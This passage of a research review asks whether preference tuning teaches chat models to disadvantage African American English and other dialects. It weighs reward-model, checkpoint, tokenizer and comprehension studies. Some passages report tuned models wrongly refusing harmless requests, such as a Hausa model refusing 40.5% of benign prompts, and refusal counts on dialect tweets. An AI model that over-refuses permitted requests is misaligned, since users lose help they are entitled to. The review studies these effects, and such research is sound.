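| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.68 | −0.07 |

On the human-written text, six models significantly favoured SAE, nine significantly favoured AAE, and two had no clear preference. Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how much each text resembled AAE. Nine models gave lower scores to texts closer to AAE, and eight gave them higher scores.

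The translations probably explain much of the difference. In an earlier validation of the respelling tool, AAE speakers rated its output about 3 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.7 for preserving meaning. The classifier gave the translated chosen answers an average AAE score of only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for human-written AAE. A reward model could therefore be penalizing the tool's strange spelling rather than AAE itself.

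The human-written texts had no prompts, so the reward models scored them as replies to an empty message, and tweets look little like a chatbot's answers. A penalty for AAE might reappear in answers to real questions. On the other hand, the crowd workers who wrote many of the SAE versions tended to remove swearing, which should have raised the SAE scores if anything. The results are evidence of a bias against text that rules have altered to resemble AAE, but not of a general bias against AAE as people write it.

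### Whether the user's dialect changes the preferred reply

In their last experiment, Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the prompt to test whether reward models favour replies in the same dialect as the user's message. The models favoured SAE replies by an average of 0.62 standard deviations after SAE prompts, and by 0.57 even after AAE prompts. All 17 models favoured SAE replies in both conditions.

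A chat model trained on such scores would learn to reply in SAE to every user. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that preference tuning makes replies more standard, whichever informal variety the user writes in. Mire and colleagues see the pattern as steering conversations away from AAE. Some users may not object to this, however. Mire and colleagues cite research by Sarah Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

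Changing the user's dialect moved the average preference by only about 0.05 standard deviations, toward replies in the same dialect. This is the more useful result for the hypothesis, although the experiment used the same translated text and compared replies in different dialects, not answers with refusals. The experiment still gives no sign that an AAE prompt greatly changes how these models rank replies.

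*The Dialect Tax* isolates the prompt more cleanly. Elle added the same correct answer to the SAE version and the speaker-written AAE version of each ReDial problem. Ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then scored the results. The dialect gap for each problem is

$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{SAE}}, y) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y)$$

A positive gap means that the answer scored higher after the SAE version. Eight of the ten models had an average gap that differed significantly from zero, but they didn't agree on its direction. Five gave higher scores after SAE and three after AAE. The direction also changed with the subject:

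| Type of problem | Average gap | Higher score after |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | SAE |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | No clear difference |
| Logic | −0.08 | AAE |
| Planning | −0.14 | AAE |

These effects are all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Elle concludes that reward models' preferences about dialect are too inconsistent to correct the gaps left by pretraining. These preferences are also too inconsistent to amount to a uniform penalty for AAE prompts.

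A deeper problem with using these gaps as evidence about chat models is that each one compares scores for the same answer after two different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues' result means such a difference can be irrelevant to training. Suppose an answer scores 5 after the SAE prompt and 4 after the AAE prompt, while a refusal scores 2 and 1. The answer has a dialect gap of 1 point, but it scores 3 points higher than the refusal in both dialects, so training would push the chat model equally towards answering in each. Since the pairwise loss never compares answers to different prompts, it is unsurprising that these gaps vary across models and tasks.

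The gaps could matter if developers used the scores in another way. For instance, a developer might collect answers to many prompts and keep only the highest-scoring ones as examples for further training. A model that gave lower scores after AAE prompts would then remove AAE from the data, making it even rarer. But for ordinary RLHF, the test needs a second reply. Researchers would score the same SAE answer and the same SAE refusal after both versions of a prompt, then calculate

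$$\big[r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y_{\text{decline}}) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y_{\text{answer}})\big] - \big[r(x_{\text{SAE}}, y_{\text{decline}}) - r(x_{\text{SAE}}, y_{\text{answer}})\big]$$

A positive result would mean that AAE raises the relative reward for declining. Neither Elle nor Mire and colleagues report this comparison, although it would require only open reward models and existing prompts.

### Dialect words on their own

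Elle also scored single words and pieces of words, each as a complete reply to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some appeared only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, and others only in the SAE texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. On average, the dialect items scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The difference was largest for Singlish and Chicano English and almost absent for Indian English.

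Elle takes this as evidence that reward models don't simply penalise dialect words, and that any penalty must come from context. The result does make it unlikely that reward models penalise all dialect vocabulary. But the words in the two lists differ in meaning, and *Calculate* is a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A reward model could score *lil* above *Calculate* even if it treated dialects equally. Comparing words with the same meaning, such as *lil* and *little*, would be a better test.

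### What reward models inherit

The question about the greatest thing ever comes from research into where reward models get their preferences. In earlier work, Christian and others scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer trained both on the same preference data.

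Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, then tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question. Compared with the models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as *success*, higher and words about relationships, such as *friends*, lower. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave the words before any tuning.

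To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma chat models, with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many pairs. Preference data can therefore override what a reward model inherits from its chat model, but this takes a lot of data, sometimes more than the researchers had.

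Christian and colleagues did not test dialect. If attitudes to dialect behave like these other preferences, a reward model could favour SAE even if no judge had marked down an answer for being in AAE. Preference data contains so few dialect examples that it would do little to correct this. The base models in *The Dialect Tax* already predicted AAE less well than SAE, and the tuned models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* favoured SAE continuations with no reward model involved. But a reward model would not necessarily score a text higher because it is more predictable.

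Elle argues that reward models don't simply inherit their dialect gaps from pretraining, because two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B had opposite gaps. The one that started from the base model gave higher scores after SAE prompts (+0.41), while the one that started from the instruction-tuned version gave higher scores after AAE prompts (−0.19). This shows that pretraining alone doesn't determine the gap, but it doesn't contradict Christian and colleagues, who measured how a reward model ranks replies to the same prompt, which the loss controls. Elle measured a difference between prompts, which the loss barely constrains.

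If a reward model inherited a bias from pretraining and passed it on to the chat model, the effect on refusals would first appear during preference tuning. Comparing the chat model before and after tuning would then suggest that tuning was the cause, even though the bias came from the model that the developer chose as the reward model's starting point. Separating these two causes would require training reward models from different starting points on the same preference data, as Christian and colleagues did, and then testing them on dialect prompts.

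## What changes between the base model and the tuned model

Tests on reward models show what preference tuning might teach a chat model about dialect, but researchers have to compare the chat model before and after tuning to find out what it learned.

### Why the comparison needs a single training run

Suppose a finished chat model declines 8% of requests in AAE and 5% of the same requests in SAE. This gap of 3 percentage points could have developed in very different ways during training. The numbers in this table are invented.

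| What happened | Gap after SFT | Gap after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning created the gap | 0 points | 3 points |
| SFT created the gap | 3 points | 3 points |
| Preference tuning halved the gap | 6 points | 3 points |

An audit of the finished model measures only the last column, which is the same in all three rows. If the third row were true, the audit could lead people to blame preference tuning for a problem that the tuning had reduced. The refusal counts in *Dialect vs Demographics* likewise can't show when in Gemma 3 12B's training any difference arose.

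Separating the effects of the tuning stages requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of the same training run. Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint, so a change between two checkpoints must come from what the developer did in between. Comparing only the base model with its final release shows the combined effect of all the stages. That is still better than testing a second company's model, which doesn't help because the two models differ in pretraining data, size and tuning.

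Few developers publish all their checkpoints. Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, for example, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effects of its SFT and its RLHF. They also point out that researchers can't use released checkpoints to test individual changes to the tuning procedure. A tuning stage combines prompts, answers, judgements and a training method, and comparing the checkpoints before and after it shows only their joint effect.

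An effect that appears at one stage of training may also originate in an earlier one. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and trained each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical SFT, the six copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Identical DPO then made them diverge. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had finished pretraining on ordinary web pages, and by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on text about safety.

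Comparing checkpoints would correctly show that refusals fell during DPO, but not that pretraining had affected how far they fell. A difference in how models learned a dialect could likewise stay hidden until tuning. This effect of pretraining nearly disappeared when the final pretraining text was a tiny fraction of the total, so it may matter less in models trained on trillions of tokens.

### How far replies move towards the user's variety

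The study by Kou and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of checkpoints on dialect. They followed 10 open models, each through a series of checkpoints. Six were OLMo models, three were Tülu models and one was Zephyr, with sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. All 10 used DPO for preference tuning, and seven had a public base model.

The researchers wrote 287 requests for things like advice, explanations and small talk. They used rules to turn each one into British English, Australian English, AAE, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, as well as informal and formal SAE. Every checkpoint answered each version six times.

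Their first measure is about the reply. It starts with density, which is how often a text uses a variety's forms when it has the chance:

$$D = \frac{\text{places where the text uses the variety's form}}{\text{places where it could have used that form}}$$

The convergence ratio then compares the replies with the requests:

$$CR = \frac{\bar{D}(\text{replies to dialect requests}) - \bar{D}(\text{replies to SAE requests})}{\bar{D}(\text{dialect requests}) - \bar{D}(\text{SAE requests})}$$

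Suppose the dialect requests use the variety's forms in 50% of possible places and the SAE versions never do. If the replies use them in 6% of places for dialect users and 1% for SAE users, the ratio is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10, which means the replies differ a tenth as much as the requests do. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests, and 0 that the replies don't differ.

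To avoid counting the user's own words, the researchers ignored quotations and any four-word run that also appears in the request. Many replies contain no word with a distinctive British spelling and no natural place for a Singlish particle, so for British English and Singlish they counted features per 100 words instead of using density.

The table gives the convergence ratios for OLMo-2-7B. A base model has no fixed way of holding a conversation, so Kou and colleagues prompted it in three ways: to continue the user's text, to answer in the tuned model's format, and to complete a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

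| Checkpoint | British spelling | AAE | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, continuing the user's text | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| Base, in the tuned model's chat format | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| Base, completing a transcript | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After SFT | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After DPO | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

British spelling gives the clearest result. Convergence falls from the transcript figure of 0.171 to 0.120 during SFT and to 0.058 during DPO, then stays level at 0.060. The 95% confidence intervals for the base model (0.137 to 0.207) and the model after DPO (0.040 to 0.076) don't overlap.

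For AAE, OLMo-2-7B appears to have answered in SAE even before tuning. When the base model completes the transcript, and so writes as the assistant, its ratio is already 0.001. When it continues the user's text instead, its ratio is 0.022, and by that measure tuning seems to remove what little convergence there was. But a model that continues the user's text is still writing as the user, so staying in AAE is expected.

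Kou and colleagues also tested 225 AAE tweets written by people, along with SAE translations. OLMo-2-7B's base model followed these more closely than the rule-generated requests when continuing the text (a ratio of 0.080) and in the chat format (0.150), but the ratio was only 0.003 in the transcript. After DPO the ratio was 0.009. Tests with rule-generated requests therefore understate how readily a base model picks up AAE, but the result still depends on the prompt.

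The step from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret because the chat format stays the same. DPO lowered convergence to informal English in all 10 lineages and to British spelling in nine. From the base model to SFT, British spelling fell under all three kinds of prompt in only three of the six lineages where the researchers could check.

Preference tuning shifts the model towards standard, fairly formal English for all users, whatever their dialect. After DPO, OLMo-2-7B still adapted to users who wrote formally, with a ratio of 0.141.

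Tuned models can have higher ratios for Nigerian Pidgin than the open models did. Kou and colleagues also tested five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their ratios for Pidgin ranged from 0.116 to 0.502, while no tuned checkpoint in the 10 lineages exceeded 0.046. For AAE, the chatbots' ratios were as low as the open models', at 0.009 or less. The chatbots' developers haven't released the checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell whether the replies in Pidgin come from tuning, pretraining or something else.

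### Which reply the training favours

Two models could both reply in SAE to everyone even if they had learned different things about their users, so Kou and colleagues also measured how each training stage changed the probability of two prepared replies with the same content. In the example about a sister and the movies, one reply matches the user's AAE ("your sister, who keep dragging you") and the other is in SAE ("who keeps dragging you").

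The first step is to measure how much a stage raised or lowered the probability of a reply *y* to a request *x*, per token:

$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives the reply before or after the stage. The "matching bonus" compares this change for both replies and both versions of the request:

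$$MB = \big[\hat{r}(x_{\text{AAE}}, y_{\text{AAE}}) - \hat{r}(x_{\text{AAE}}, y_{\text{SAE}})\big] - \big[\hat{r}(x_{\text{SAE}}, y_{\text{AAE}}) - \hat{r}(x_{\text{SAE}}, y_{\text{SAE}})\big]$$

The first bracket measures how far the tuning stage shifted the model toward the AAE reply when the user wrote in AAE, and the second measures this when the user wrote in SAE. Subtracting the second from the first removes any general preference for or against AAE in replies, leaving only the part of the shift that depends on the user's dialect.

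For example, suppose that after the AAE request, training changed the AAE reply by −0.030 and the SAE reply by +0.010, a difference of −0.040. After the SAE request, it changed the AAE reply by −0.012 and the SAE reply by +0.010, a difference of −0.022. The matching bonus is −0.040 − (−0.022), or −0.018. Training made the AAE reply less likely after both requests, but more so after the AAE request.

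Those four changes are invented, but −0.018 is the average Kou and colleagues found for AAE in OLMo-2-7B's DPO stage (95% confidence interval −0.024 to −0.012). It looks small because it is an average per token, but over two replies of 100 tokens each it adds up to −1.8. This means that DPO cut the odds of the AAE reply relative to the SAE reply by a factor about six times as large for the AAE user as for the SAE user.

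The table shows four of the 10 lineages, with all values multiplied by 100. The last two columns give the average bonus for British and Australian spelling minus the average for AAE and Singlish. The adjusted version accounts for the matching reply's length and its likelihood before DPO.

| DPO stage of | AAE | Singlish | British | Spelling minus dialect | The same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
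| OLMo-2-7B | −1.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Tülu-3-8B | −1.8 | −2.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −2.6 | −2.5 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.0 | 7.1 | 1.7 | −3.1 | 1.2 |

After adjustment, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all 10 lineages, with a pooled difference of 0.020 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.027). This preference is relative, since OLMo-3-7B's DPO stage discouraged matching any of these users, but discouraged it least for British ones. The bonus for matching AAE was negative in nine of the 10 lineages.

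OLMo-2-32B is the exception, and its result reverses without the adjustment. Its DPO stage raised the probability of replies that were unlikely under the SFT model, and replies in dialect were among the least likely. The adjustment is reasonable, but Kou and colleagues added the adjusted test after registering their plans. Their preregistered test gave a positive result in nine lineages, but the confidence interval was above zero in only two.

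The effect of DPO depended on the variety the request was written in, although well under 1% of the preference prompts used to tune these models probably contain dialect. This bears on the hypothesis because it is evidence that tuning can make behaviour depend on form. But both prepared replies answer the user, so the matching bonus can't measure whether tuning also makes a model more likely to decline.

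The pattern is also not specific to preference tuning. In OLMo-2-7B, the unadjusted advantage of British and Australian spelling was 0.032 during SFT, more than twice the 0.014 during DPO. The advantage was also larger during SFT than during DPO in OLMo-2-1B. The final reinforcement learning stage in OLMo-2-7B changed very little.

### Prestige or spelling

Kou and colleagues had ranked the varieties by prestige in advance, using studies of people's attitudes. British English came first, Australian English second, and the other four tied for last. Convergence followed this order closely in OLMo-2-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.778 in the base model and 0.845 after DPO. Tuning lowered convergence overall, but the order was already present in the base model.

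These correlations show little more than that the two varieties with British-style spelling ranked above the other four. With four varieties tied at the bottom, the highest possible value is 0.845, and any model that converges most to British English and second most to Australian English will reach it. If those two trade places, the value is 0.778.

This difference could reflect prestige, or it could arise because writing *colour* for *color* is easier than adopting another variety's grammar. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these explanations. In seven of the 10 lineages, Singlish particles and British spelling had bonuses of matching size but opposite sign, although both are matters of vocabulary or spelling. This suggests that grammar isn't the whole explanation, but a particle like *lah* has a very different function from the *u* in *colour*.

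Several of the predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed:

- They expected the gap between prestigious and stigmatised forms in replies to grow most during preference tuning. It shrank in all 10 lineages, from 0.230 in OLMo-2-7B's base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO. The larger fall came during SFT in all seven lineages with a public base model.
- They expected tuned models to keep adapting to informal SAE while ignoring stigmatised dialects, but adaptation to informal SAE collapsed as well.
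- They expected replies to dialect users to be more formal than replies to equally informal SAE users. After DPO, none of the 24 comparisons showed this, and 19 showed slightly less formal replies.
- They expected convergence to rise steadily as they added matching dialect pairs to the preference data, but it rose only at the largest amount.

The prediction that models could produce most dialect features on request was only partly correct, and the researchers never ran a planned comparison with covert prejudice against speakers. The first two failures matter most for the hypothesis. Preference tuning did not create a visible gap between users of different language varieties, at least in how models write to them.

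### Accuracy and form before and after tuning

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues compared checkpoints of models that are now old. In their word-guessing test, SFT on Mistral 7B raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. OpenChat, a different SFT of the same base model, gained 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points. SFT improved accuracy for all three dialects but widened the gap between American and Indian English by 14 to 16 points.

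Preference tuning then produced a further significant gain for American English in Zephyr, which was tuned from the first of these SFT models, but no significant change in Starling, which was tuned from OpenChat. However, the transcripts came from different games rather than paired prompts, so American players' hints may have been easier for the model for reasons other than dialect, such as references to American culture.

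Ryan and colleagues also found that Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 opinion poll, with a correlation of 0.93. Yet the chat model trained with it kept roughly the same ranking as its base model. They conclude that reward models have little influence on subjects that don't come up during tuning. If the same were true of dialect, a tuned model would mostly treat dialects as its base model does. The matching bonuses suggest that this isn't entirely so, since DPO changed how models treated AAE users even though the tuning data contained very few AAE prompts.

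Later studies have mostly compared the form of replies. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on eight Arabic dialects. The base version of Cohere's Command-R+ stayed in the user's dialect better than the tuned version, which tended to reply in Modern Standard Arabic. But part of the base model's advantage came from repeating the prompt, and native speakers judged that it often failed to do what the user asked. The tuned models generally understood and carried out requests in dialect, so misunderstanding does not explain their tendency to reply in the standard. The tuned Llama 3.1, however, was among the best at staying in the dialect.

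*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) found a similar change across 16 models. Instruction-tuned models adapted less to the conversational style of a dialogue than pretrained ones did. This supports the general trend, although the study measured style rather than dialect.

Tuning can put even a standard variety such as British English at a greater disadvantage. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared how well models predict British and American forms of the same text. In five model families, models predicted the British forms less well, and the gap was larger after tuning than before. American forms made up 76% of the regional words and spellings counted in 21 tuning datasets, and 81% in the part used for preferences, reward models and safety. Nayeem and Rafiei caution that comparing base and tuned models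 doesn't isolate the effect of any single part of tuning.

### Refusal and abstention from stage to stage

These studies measure whether a model replies in the user's variety, predicts text in that variety well, or answers correctly. None was designed to measure whether tuning makes a model decline to answer. Three other studies measure how refusal or abstention changes with tuning, but they don't use dialect prompts, and their results give the hypothesis little support.

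In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, SFT taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and DPO on a general preference dataset then removed much of that behaviour. Preference tuning can therefore lower refusal rates. However, this dataset rewarded helpful answers more broadly, and training on preference pairs about safety could have the opposite effect.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used preference pairs in Hausa. After SFT on the highest-quality examples, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO on the preference pairs cut this to 11.0%, close to the rate before tuning, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. However, Hausa is a separate language and the tuning data were in Hausa, whereas the hypothesis concerns dialects that the tuning data leave out.

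The best evidence on abstention comes from *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested Tülu 3 checkpoints on questions that a model should decline to answer. The model generally got better at abstaining during SFT and DPO. But on questions that left out necessary information, it abstained less after tuning than before, with a sharp drop during SFT. The final reinforcement learning reduced abstention further. The researchers suspect that the tuning data contained too few questions with missing information.

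This result doesn't fit the hypothesis well. A dialect request that a model can't understand resembles a question with missing information more than one with, say, a false premise. Tülu 3's tuning made it more likely to answer questions with missing information anyway. That fits the confident misreadings of AAE and Pidgin better than it fits a habit of declining.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to count refusals or abstentions on paired dialect prompts at each checkpoint of a training run. *The Dialect Tax* covers every stage of development, but uses separate models for different stages and measures accuracy and uncertainty. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* counted refusals before and after a round of training, but that round started from a finished chat model.

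Kou and colleagues also counted refusals incidentally in their test with real tweets, because they excluded any pair in which the model had refused either version. For OLMo-2-7B after DPO, this removed 22% of the pairs. The model refused 17% of the SAE versions and 12% of the AAE originals. These figures imply that it refused only the SAE version in about 10% of pairs and only the AAE version in about 5%.

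The difference is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The tweets come from the dataset in which translators often removed swear words, so a reaction to profanity would have pushed the result the other way. But there were only 225 tweets, most tweets aren't requests, and the researchers identified refusals by looking for set phrases. They also give these rates only for the checkpoint after DPO, so we can't tell whether preference tuning widened or narrowed the difference.

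The missing study would take fairly little work, since the checkpoints are public. Researchers could count how often each tuned checkpoint declines each version of a request. They could also adapt the matching bonus by replacing its two prepared replies with a refusal and an answer, both in SAE. Because a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer, they should compare the total change in log probability instead of the change per token. A positive result would mean that the stage had made refusal more likely for the dialect user than for the SAE user. The adapted bonus would detect small changes even in models that rarely refuse, and would also work with a base model.

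## Explanations that need no preference tuning: tokenizers, scarce data and poor comprehension

A dialect gap could have causes unrelated to preference tuning. The tokenizer might break dialect words into awkward pieces, the base model's training data might contain too little dialect, or the finished model might misread the request. These explanations overlap, since a model trained on little text in a dialect is more likely to misread it. But each leads to predictions that the tuning hypothesis does not.

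### Tokenizers

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Most chat models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of single bytes (in English, single characters), finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds that pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

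Dialect spellings are often rare. In an example from *The Dialect Tax*, *building* is one token but *buildin'* becomes three: *build*, *in* and an apostrophe. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) give a similar example, *doing* and *doin*, in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, and point out that a spelling missing from the tokenizer's training sample can never become a single token. The model then has to learn that the pieces together mean the same as the standard word.

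If tokenization caused the accuracy gap between AAE and SAE, the gap should shrink when the model reads both versions one character at a time. Elle tested this with the ReDial problems on nine tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. In 93% of pairs, the models were still less certain about what came next in the AAE version.

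The way a tokenizer splits dialect words in a prompt is therefore probably not the main cause of the gap, but the test could have missed a modest effect. With only nine models, a simple count would be significant only if at least eight changed in the same direction. Reading single characters also makes the problems harder. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that three tuned models kept between 62% and 91% of their usual performance on average.

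The tokenizer could also hurt performance earlier, during training. Elle changed only the tokenization of problems given to finished models, which had been trained on text tokenized in the usual way. Wegmann and colleagues trained small BERT models, an older type of language model, from scratch with different tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer affected performance, and the largest influence was the rule for dividing text into word-like units before any merging. For instance, a rule that always separates letters from punctuation prevents *buildin'* from becoming one token. Nobody has run this experiment on a large chat model, and it would be very expensive.

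Zheng and colleagues also gave base models a request split into single characters. The models treated the odd tokens as misspellings and imitated them, producing text like "I aam glade tio hear". After SFT, the models replied fluently, even though their tuning data had contained no text split this way. The ablations suggest that the important change was learning to treat the request and the reply as separate turns, so that the model no longer had to continue in the user's style. Strange tokens are not a dialect, but the result bears directly on the tuning hypothesis because tuning on ordinary text clearly made the models more tolerant of unfamiliar input.

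### Scarce data in pretraining

AAE makes up a tiny share of pretraining text, partly because developers filter what they collect. A typical filter scores each document, and the developer drops those that score too low. Language filters keep text that is recognisably English, toxicity filters remove offensive content, and quality filters keep text that resembles a set of good examples. Each can unintentionally remove AAE.

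Block lists are the crudest kind of filter. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), C4's block list removed 42% of the documents classified as AAE but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues later reported counts that imply a loss of about 37% for AAE. They also found that the block list changed the mix of AAE features. The missing copula was the most common feature before filtering but became much rarer afterwards.

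Quality filters can be biased by the texts chosen as examples of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) notes that many filters use Wikipedia, books and newswire for this purpose. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3 and ran it on high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

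The use of Wikipedia as an example of good text does not fully explain the filters' bias, however. In Deas and colleagues' tests, three filters did not favour White Mainstream English, and two of those used Wikipedia in this way. Most of the filters tested were also more likely to keep transcripts of spoken AAE than tweets or hip hop lyrics. Such transcripts are scarce online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that where developers look for text may matter more than how they filter it.

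More data would help with some dialect differences more than others. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways and trained BERT on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 of them. When they changed spellings, as in *poodz* for *boots*, a few examples helped but further ones added little. When they changed the words themselves, as in *buskin* for *boot*, the model needed far more examples but then improved enormously. This suggests that scarce data explains trouble with unfamiliar vocabulary better than it explains trouble with respelling, where the tokenizer is an obstacle. BERT is tiny by current standards, so modern models may handle both much better.

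If scarce data explains the gap, the gap should exist before tuning begins. Consistent with this, base models predict AAE less well than SAE, and Kou and colleagues found that a base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones. Both findings suggest that tuning does not cause the whole difference.

These explanations don't rule out preference tuning as a reason models decline to answer prompts in dialect. A model could start with a poor grasp of dialect and then learn during preference tuning to say "I don't know" whenever it understands a prompt poorly. Scarce pretraining data and preference tuning would then both be causes, and adding dialect data at either stage might help.

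A direct test would hold the tuning fixed and vary the amount of dialect in pretraining, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did with other kinds of text. If the model pretrained on more AAE refused fewer AAE requests, scarce pretraining data would be at least part of the cause.

### Poor comprehension

A model that misreads a request may answer wrongly, whether or not tuning has taught it to decline. The best evidence comes from ReDial, the benchmark that Elle used. Lin, Mao and colleagues built it from seven existing benchmarks, including HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics (*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, 2024).

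The 13 AAE speakers who rewrote the problems had to make them sound natural while keeping every number, condition and technical detail. Annotators with a background in computer science handled the programming problems. Other AAE speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing. GPT-4o flagged possible errors, and a person reviewed each one.

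Across all the models tested, average accuracy fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE when the models answered directly. *The Dialect Tax* repeated the comparison in 2026 with eight newer models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower in AAE in all 16 cases. The table shows some results from both studies.

| Model | Study | SAE | AAE | Gap in points |
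|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | Lin and colleagues | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | Lin and colleagues | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| o1 | Lin and colleagues | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5, step by step | *The Dialect Tax* | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, step by step | *The Dialect Tax* | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | *The Dialect Tax* | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |

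The average gap in the newer study is about 3.4 points, half the gap in the original, but this may not mean models have improved. Elle corrected mistakes in the problems, removed duplicates and made the planning problems harder by requiring answers in seconds. Single figures can also mislead. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point fall came from the planning problems, where its accuracy dropped from 78% to 31%. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy on those problems fell by only 10 points, and its overall gap was about 4 points.

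Lin and colleagues also tested whether AAE is harder only because it looks unfamiliar. They added errors to the SAE problems until these were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions. The two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, still did worse on AAE than on misspelled SAE of similar perplexity. The smaller Phi-3 Mini did not show this pattern clearly. Elle's comparison with random noise is consistent with the larger models' results.

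Lin and colleagues conclude that the gap is not simply due to a lack of understanding. But matching perplexity controls for how predictable a text is, not for how well a model understands it. A reader can often correct a typo without knowing anything about the writer, but to understand *He don't take no breaks*, they need to know that the two negatives don't cancel. The result suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation, but misreading remains a strong candidate.

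Some of the errors they describe look like misreadings. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and didn't use the function name it had been given. Phrases such as "half as much as he be runnin'" led to mistakes about quantities. Words such as *up*, *gon* and *gotta* predicted GPT-4o's errors slightly better than a list of well-documented AAE features did. *Up* often appeared in ordinary phrases, such as "wrap it up" where the SAE version had "encode the answer".

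In another experiment, models were asked to rephrase each problem in standard English before answering it. This generally raised accuracy in both varieties, but accuracy on AAE remained below what the models had achieved on SAE without rephrasing. This shortfall fits misreading better than it fits a different behaviour that tuning taught the model to produce when it sees dialect. A model that misread the dialect would carry the mistake into its own translation, whereas rephrasing should have removed much of the trigger for a learned behaviour. However, the original AAE was still in the prompt and could have continued to affect the answer.

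Some of the AAE problems may also be more ambiguous than the originals, despite the checks. Testing AAE speakers on both versions would help. If they did equally well, the loss of accuracy would have to come from the models.

### A few grammar rules and a headline of 20%

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, looked for the grammatical features that cause such errors. They used Multi-VALUE to rewrite questions from three benchmarks in six dialects and left the answer options unchanged. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, and reported that accuracy fell by up to 20%.

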